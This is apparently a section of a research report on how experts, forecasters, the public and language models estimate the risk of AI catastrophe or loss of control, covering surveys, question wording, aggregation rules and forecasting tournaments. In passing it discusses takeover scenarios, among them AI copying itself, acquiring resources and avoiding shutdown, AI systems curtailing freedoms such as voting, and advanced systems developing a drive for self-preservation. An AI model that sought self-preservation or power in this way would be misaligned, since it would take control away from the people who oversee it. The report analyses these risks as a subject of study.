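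*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends combining approaches that depend on different conditions, so that the overall plan can still work if some conditions fail. If three independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, a plan that needs all three has a 12.5% chance of success, and a plan that needs any one of them has an 87.5% chance. Google's safety plan has a little of this breadth, since it aims both to stop the company's models from pursuing misaligned goals and to limit the harm if one does.

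Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people working with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers. But the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down frontier development, which he thinks has a chance of working. If so, some of the chance of survival under Plan A would come from cases where people abandon the plan.

None of these conditional figures measures how much a campaign for Plan A would reduce the risk. Governments might agree to cooperate only if early, unmistakable warnings had already made AI easier to manage, and part of the gap between 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A would then come from the warnings. Or they might agree only after discovering that alignment was unusually hard, in which case comparing the two figures would understate how much the agreement helped.

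## Surveying researchers and pooling their answers

Most of the estimates so far come from people who think about AI risk for a living. For readers who distrust that small group, an alternative is to survey a much larger number of people who work on AI. The research group AI Impacts did this in October 2023 and received answers from 2,778 researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

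The survey team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 people. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people who worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. In a pilot, the team offered some people $50 and others nothing. Those offered money responded much more often, so the team offered it to everyone. About 15% of the people with working addresses took part.

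### Three wordings of one question

Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They gave each respondent one of three wordings of the question at random. The table uses figures from the preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and the journal version.

| What causes the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
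|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The question behind the 5% result covers disempowerment as well as extinction, though many headlines reported it as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey (2025) concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. The second wording is closest to this report's subject, but it counts a loss of control only if the result is extinction or something similarly severe.

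The first two rows are inconsistent, because the second median is twice the first even though the second probability can't be higher. If people fail to control AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused their extinction, so every case that fits the second wording also fits the first. The first also includes other cases, such as deliberate misuse of an obedient AI system.

Each respondent saw only one wording, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were assigned at random, so their beliefs should have been much the same. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10% for these two wordings.

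The doubling of the median overstates the inconsistency. People tend to answer in round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%. The share who gave at least 10% was 47% with the first wording and 51% with the second. That four-point difference moved the median from 5% to 10% because it raised the share above half.

A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group for the probability of a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and another group for the probability of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood. Mentioning "human inability to control" AI may have raised researchers' estimates in the same way.

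AI Impacts argues that the survey still supports a lower limit. If half of a random group puts the chance of catastrophe within 100 years at 5% or more, then at least half of all respondents should put the chance of catastrophe at any time at 5% or more. This is reasonable, but the same argument applied to the second wording implies that at least half should put the chance of catastrophe from AI in general at 10% or more, and only 47% of those asked directly did. The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers see a risk of several per cent, but it gives little reason to choose 5% over 10%.

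Other answers were even more sensitive to wording. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. They call this surprising, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes the most extreme known case, a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. If AI researchers respond similarly, their 5% could stand for a far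 lower probability.

AI Impacts doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant a much smaller number. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 20% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny number. And researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. If people were merely misjudging small numbers, more thought should have lowered their answers. These are good replies, but they don't show which format gives better answers, since percentages may push answers up and examples of very rare events may push them down.

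### Who took part

Critics of the survey have objected to its questions, its funding and its respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that someone will build machines that can outperform people at every task. The three wordings in the table don't contain that assumption, but another question does. It asked all respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and the mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%.

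Dietterich also doubted that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Grace replies that the guesses are useful even if they are unreliable, because they show that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, which people used to deny.

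Other critics pointed out that the survey's funders include supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and gives high priority to AI risk. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any particular donor because this kind of work is easy to fund. Much of the money also went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias.

The hardest criticism to answer is about the 85% of invited researchers who didn't respond. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who ignored her invitation, correctly guessed that busy senior people would be less likely to reply. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, but those who did gave similar answers to everyone else. About 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among respondents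 with more than 20 years in their field, the figure was 48%. Researchers who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, but their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, so including more of them would have raised the overall median.

Comparing ages and citations can't rule out that people's opinions affected whether they replied. If researchers who give at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome were 1.5 times as likely to respond as the rest, which is about as large as the differences Grace and colleagues found between demographic groups, the true share of such researchers would be 48% instead of 58%. That is enough to put the true median below 5%. If they were twice as likely to respond, the share would be 41%, and if they were four times as likely, about 25%. The bias would therefore have to be enormous for only a small fraction of researchers to be this worried.

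AI Impacts has some evidence against a large response bias. Only 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. However, when AI Impacts later asked non-respondents why they had not taken part, 2 of the 12 who replied objected to the likely effects of such research.

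Surveys could also be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect a technology to end in disaster are less likely to choose a career building it.

### An audience that chose to come

A study from Harvard shows how much answers can differ when people know the subject before they decide to take part. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk by Nate Soares on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 who completed a survey both before and after the talk. The main question used AI Impacts' first wording, with an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

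Before Soares spoke, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' 5%. Self-selection probably explains much of this, since people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical of the public. The guest list at the Summit on Existential Security, where the median was 25%, was similarly unrepresentative.

Some of the difference has other causes. The added instruction excludes futures in which governments step in, so it should raise the answer of anyone whose probabilities are consistent. AI Impacts let people type any number, while the Harvard audience chose from seven ranges, with 40–60% in the middle. People who are unsure often pick a middle option. The Harvard survey also took place more than two years later, after much progress in AI.

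On a second question, asked before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

After the talk, the median answer to the main question rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The newcomers' first answers were probably not firm beliefs if an hour's talk could change most of them. The same may be true of the many researchers in the 2023 survey who had hardly thought about the question.

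### Worry and probability

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey run from University College London, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risks. The team concluded that AI researchers' views of risk are surprisingly close to the public's, and that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern people.

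Both surveys could be right, because the same people could truthfully give both sets of answers. Suppose 1,000 researchers all believe there is a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction and a 90% chance that it fills public debate with falsehoods within five years. If the falsehoods worry all of them more, nobody will name extinction as their greatest worry, but the median probability of extinction will still be 5%. Which harm worries a person most depends on how likely each one is, how bad it would be, how soon it would come and whether they feel able to do anything about it. Asking for only one worry also leaves the others unrecorded.

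The 2023 survey contains a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem. Very powerful AI systems with the wrong goals reducing the role of humans in decisions ranked near the bottom by the share of respondents who called for extreme concern. These respondents came from the same group whose median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% to 10%.

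*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that how much experts worry about a risk can differ from how severe they think it is. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when they chose the three that concerned them most over five years, but twentieth by severity. Part of this difference may be due to who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields.

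The 3% raises a doubt about the 5%, though. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and someone who took that figure seriously and cared mainly about expected deaths would probably name extinction first. Few researchers did. Perhaps they care more about near and certain harms, or perhaps many of them say 5% when asked for a number but don't otherwise think about it. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

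The London survey also has a problem with non-response. According to AI Impacts, which has a stake in the comparison, only 4% of those invited responded, and about a fifth of the completed surveys were left out of the results. Even a perfect survey of researchers' worries wouldn't measure how probable they think a catastrophe is.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

These surveys don't explain why researchers disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements about AI and found that their answers tended to fall into two patterns. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Experts who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced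 systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

The table gives average agreement with three of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
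| Existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best humans | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The first statement is close to the definition of a controllable outcome. Safety researchers strongly reject it, and the other two groups are near the middle of the scale. The third statement affects the unconditional probability, because someone who thinks current methods will fail to produce advanced AI may see little danger soon, even if advanced AI would be uncontrollable.

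The labels fit respondents only loosely. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, which is weak enough that many people still hold a mixture of both views. About 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought that others overstate those risks.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. About 63% of the experts knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it.

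But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry could cause the reading rather than result from it. In Field's experiment, respondents read a short passage chosen at random, either an argument about the dangers of technology or a news story that didn't mention existential risk, and their views hardly changed. This gives little support to the idea that information changes minds, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

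Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to accept. The averages for safety researchers come from about ten people at most, mainly from one fellowship programme. Even so, the two patterns matter for any such survey, because the overall result will depend on how many people of each type reply.

### Asking language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question in AI Impacts' first wording (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026), repeating it five times at every reasoning setting each model offered. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in 2023. In 88% of answers, the models named a loss of control over AI as the main cause.

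This agreement is good evidence only if the models could have made different mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, which probably includes the 2023 survey and newspaper articles about it. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also train their models to answer in similar ways, which may partly explain the cautious-sounding 10%. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

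Statisticians can express the loss of information as an effective number of independent answers. If *n* answers have errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the effective number is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are equivalent to about two independent models (241 ÷ 121). With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about ten. Nobody knows the true correlation, and it can't be inferred from the narrow spread of answers, because a shared error moves every answer in the same direction. The answers could cluster around 10% whether a well-informed estimate would be 1% or 40%.

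Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, produced higher estimates, from about 7% for a very cheap model to 13% for a very expensive one. Simple copying doesn't obviously explain this pattern. More capable models might understand the danger better, or they might have absorbed more writing by people who worry about AI. Kauk doesn't claim to know which.

The human answers in the comparison were three years old by then. AI Impacts had run another survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but Kauk still used the 2023 figures. Human researchers aren't fully independent of each other either, since they read the same papers and argue about the same essays, so their 1,321 answers carry less information than 1,321 independent answers would.

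### Turning many answers into one

Getting a single number from a survey requires choosing a rule for combining the answers. Suppose five people put the probability of losing control of AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The mean of their answers is 23.2% and the median is 5%.

A third rule uses odds. The five answers correspond to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 9 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is the fifth root of their product:

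(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/4 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.065.

Odds of 0.065 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.065 ÷ 1.065, or about 6%. The next table shows how each rule responds when one person changes their mind.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | Highest answer falls from 90% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.2% | 23.2% | 15.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

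The mean is the right answer for someone who thinks one of the five people understands the situation but has no idea which. That person should give each answer a weight of one fifth, just as the inhabitants of the 900 planets should have used the mean risk. The drawback is that one pessimist's answer accounts for 18 of the 23.2 percentage points. The mean also barely changes if an optimist says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, though the difference matters a great deal to the optimist.

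The median limits the influence of people who misread the question or answer as a joke, because one wild answer can't move it far. It also describes the typical respondent, which is usually what a journalist wants to report. But it can be very unstable when opinion splits into two camps. Suppose everyone who sees AI as a tool answers 1%, and everyone who sees it as an agent answers 30%. If the second camp grows from 49% of respondents to 51%, the median jumps from 1% to 30%, while the mean moves only from 15.2% to 15.8%. In a survey with a response rate of 15%, the mix of people who reply could plausibly shift by two points.

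The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to small probabilities than the ordinary mean does, and it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after combining their answers. Suppose all five people see a test result that is three times as likely if humans will lose control as if they won't. Each person's odds triple, so the geometric mean triples too, and the combined probability is about 16% in either order. With the ordinary mean, updating the combined 23.2% gives 48%, but combining the five updated answers gives 31%.

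This rule fails when anyone answers 0%, because one zero makes the product zero. Enough researchers answered 0% in 2023 to make this a real problem. An analyst can replace each zero with a small number, but the table shows how much the result depends on whether that number is one in a thousand or one in a million.

All three rules can also give answers that are too moderate. Suppose five people start at 10%, and each then privately sees a different, independent piece of evidence that is three times as likely if humans will lose control. Each person moves to 25%, so all three rules give 25%. Someone who had seen all five pieces of evidence would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 3⁵, or 243, and reach 96%. Most of the arguments about AI are public, so AI researchers probably hold little private evidence of this kind. Pushing their combined answer far beyond the average would therefore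 count the same evidence many times.

Combining forecasts of dates requires even more choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst must first fit a curve to the few dates and probabilities each person gives and then combine the curves. Grace and colleagues took the mean of the curves to get their date of 2047.

The 1,321 answers to the first wording of the extinction question have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median better describes a typical researcher, but a government making a decision with no reason to trust one researcher over another should start closer to 16%.

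## Running forecasting tournaments and standing panels

The researchers in AI Impacts' survey each answered once, alone, without having to defend their figures to anyone who disagreed. In a forecasting tournament, participants all forecast the same precisely worded events, write down their reasons, read and challenge each other's, and can then revise their forecasts. The organisers also pay for good work. If people give different answers only because they read a question differently or never heard the other side's case, a tournament should bring their figures closer together.

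### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records on short-range questions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers. They first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's work.

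The AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, meaning that it would kill everyone or cut the world's population below 5,000. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. They gave a 2.13% probability to an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, about half their figure for a nuclear catastrophe of the same size.

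Many arguments for a low extinction figure were about logistics. To get the population below 5,000, an AI system would have to search deserts, small islands and jungle villages for people who posed no threat to it. This difficulty is a fair reason to doubt extinction but not an AI takeover, so the tournament's extinction figures are weak evidence about whether humans will stay in control.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The table compares their answers with their own tournament forecasts.

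| Human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The comparison is rough because the later questions didn't define extinction and only about 20 AI experts answered them. Still, the two groups' estimates are much closer when they assume that the technology exists and look a century further ahead. Part of their disagreement was about when AI would become powerful, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found that both groups had underestimated AI progress over the following few years. The lower two rows are more relevant than the first to a reader who now thinks AGI by 2070 is nearly certain.

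### Four months of argument

Discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money by persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An expert at 3% who thought the superforecasters, at 0.38%, were equally good judges of AI risk might have moved to about 1% by taking the geometric mean of the two odds. A superforecaster who thought the same of the experts might have moved up to the same figure. Since neither group moved much, each probably thought the other was less reliable on this subject.

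Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been ideal reasoners weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when they won't learn the result soon enough to be embarrassed by it. As evidence, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

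The overestimate is clearly a mistake about other people. The pattern in the forecasts is harder to interpret, because someone who thinks only future systems will be dangerous would also expect the next few years to look fairly ordinary.

Some participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for comments, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another had often changed their mind in conversation, but perhaps never in a comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

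The experts were also more likely than the superforecasters to have been to an effective altruism meetup (about 42% compared with 9%). People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war as well, so some of the disagreement was probably about how fragile the world is in general.

### Paying people to predict each other

Organisers in 2022 could not reward forecasters for accuracy about 2100, because the outcomes would not be known for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. In the tournament, each participant gave their own probability for a long-range event and guessed what the experts and the superforecasters would say. If the superforecasters' median was 0.4%, a participant who had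 guessed 0.5% would score better than one who had guessed 5%, and the organisers could calculate the scores as soon as the answers were in.

The idea is that two careful people who can't confer, each paid to guess the other's answer, may do best to work out what the evidence supports and trust the other to do the same. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* that the technique had done well in earlier experiments. But people can also settle on a familiar number. The background material for the tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of them were 5%. A participant who privately believed 30% would have been wise to guess that other people's answers were much closer to 5%.

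Participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, not far above the superforecasters' 2.13%. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, this is a reason to favour the lower figures. Some evidence supports this link for short-range questions, but nobody can yet check it for questions about 2100.

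Superforecasters also had better reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting each other. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small community that spends a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may have known what their friends thought.

### The effect of asking for odds

In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when people gave odds and saw examples of rare events. The tournament's figures may also depend on the question format, but the institute hadn't tried both formats on the experts and superforecasters. A staff member, speaking personally in the discussion of the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts already had considered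 views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

Another reader replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. Perhaps asking for odds would lower the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, making the experts the less worried group.

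The examples may have mattered more than the format. A third commenter suggested testing this by showing some people very rare events as percentages and others common events as odds, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

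### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller and more intense version of the same exercise with 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics. All of the worried participants were experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried participants spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the worried group's was 25%. Eight weeks later the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the project's arguments.

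The worried group and the sceptics could each summarise the other's arguments well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But a reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary left out an important claim, that avoiding extinction needs many things to go right. The worried group had put this claim first in its summary of its own position. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

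The organisers asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning events, usually before 2030, that would change their minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of this, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

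A tenfold increase sounds like a promising way to settle the argument. But a consistent person's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. For a sceptic, this means that

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% ≈ 0.1%.

The sceptic therefore has a 99% chance of lowering their forecast only from 0.1% to 0.091%. For a typical pair of opponents, one of the best cruxes would on average narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points. The institute points out that if a single question could be expected to narrow the gap by much more, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

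The groups also differed on what evidence would change their estimates. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment, and would also have changed their estimates a lot in response to a year-long war between major powers, perhaps because war would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. The near-term economic effects of AI would not have changed either group's estimates much, but seeing their own peers change their minds would have.

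Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance, the worried group 88%). They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass human abilities in every important area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would still be hard for such systems, and how well society would respond.

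Some of the disagreement came from how each group thinks about the future in general. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. One reader suggested that worried people rely on long arguments only because predicting a break with the past requires more explanation. Another agreed, but thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them.

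The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, so their 0.12% wasn't a prediction that AI would be safe. Rodriguez had expected sceptics to trust in good regulation or good engineering, and was struck that many of them mainly thought the harm would come later.

### Searching for early signs

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic way to look for cruxes. Interviewers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for an event, at least 10% likely, that would change this figure a lot. Interviewees could then assume the event had happened and name another that would matter next, creating a tree of possible futures with a different extinction estimate on each branch. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters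 estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

A question has a high value of information if its answer is likely to move a forecaster a long way. The Brier score can illustrate the idea. Imagine a forecaster who gives extinction a 10% chance and so expects a score of 0.09. There is a 20% chance of an event that would raise the estimate to 30%, and if the event doesn't happen, the estimate will fall to 5%. After learning which has happened, the forecaster will expect a score of

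0.2 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.08.

Knowing whether extinction will happen would cut the expected score from 0.09 to zero, the maximum possible reduction. The question cuts it by 0.01, or about 11% of that maximum. To the sceptics, the METR result would be worth less than 0.1% of the maximum, because they thought it so unlikely.

McCaslin and colleagues also expressed their results as a percentage of the maximum. The best question, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response fails, scored 6.3%. The second-best, at 3.6%, was about a set of events in which AI systems take away people's ordinary freedoms by 2030, for example by stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Such an event would be a warning about control even if nobody had died.

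For comparison, the team took the AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular forecasting websites. The best scored only 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. Among questions with later dates, they were 11 times as informative, but the result was not statistically significant.

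Only eight people made these forecasts, and they made them very quickly. They were also predicting their own reactions to events that hadn't happened. In 2030 the institute can check whether they change their minds as they said they would.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A tournament records what people thought at one time. Karger compares the Forecasting Research Institute's longer-term aim to the surveys of professional forecasters that economists have used since the 1960s to track expectations about inflation and growth. The institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most rounds, or "waves", have covered new subjects. The eighth wave, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was the first to repeat an earlier question, about AI's effect on society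 by 2040.

The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for a global catastrophe caused by AI, under two assumptions about how capable AI becomes by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
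| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe here means the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. A permanent AI takeover that killed few people wouldn't count, so the figures don't measure the probability of losing control. The hypothetical person in the earlier ladder of outcomes, who gave a 24% chance of losing control in some way, might answer the panel's question with only about 6%, their figure for extinction or near-extinction.

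Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress adds to the danger because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035. For the experts, that implies about a 31% chance of one by then.

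The experts also thought that AI would account for about two-thirds of catastrophic risk this century under rapid progress, and about 30% under slow progress. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that it's hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If so, part of AI's share comes from wars and pandemics that might have happened without AI.

The panel gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. The question's wording made that clear, but the order is probably still relevant to anyone interested in whether governments can restrain AI.

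### A dispute over 23%

The institute originally reported that the average expert on the panel saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the panellists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality.

A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist who was certain progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The critic also objected that the scenario closest to reality might still be a poor match for it. The institute accepted the correction and now reports the result as a predicted share of the panel.

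The mistake would matter to anyone who wanted a single estimate of risk from the ninth wave. They would naturally multiply the risk under each scenario by the chance of that scenario and add the results, but the 23% can't be used as the chance of rapid progress. Readers have to supply that chance themselves. If slow progress were the only alternative, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80% would raise the estimated risk by 2100 from 3.6% to 8.4%.

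### AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also has AI systems forecast these risks. Every week, four leading models each search the web, read sources, and give a probability with a short explanation (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The institute publishes the median of the four probabilities. The next table compares the figures for 10 September 2026, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), with the expert panel's answers to a similar question with no assumption about the speed of progress.

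| Global catastrophe caused by AI | Four AI models | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models' forecast for a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 19%, compared with 10% for the experts. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, forecasts from individual models ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The median can change within weeks, and Harford later reported a figure below 5% for 2050.

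Human forecasters get tired, so the institute can ask models about many more outcomes, including human disempowerment, cyberattacks and incidents caused by misaligned AI. It also asks about losses of different sizes. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates $2.2 million of damage with one death. A purely financial disaster can therefore reach the threshold.

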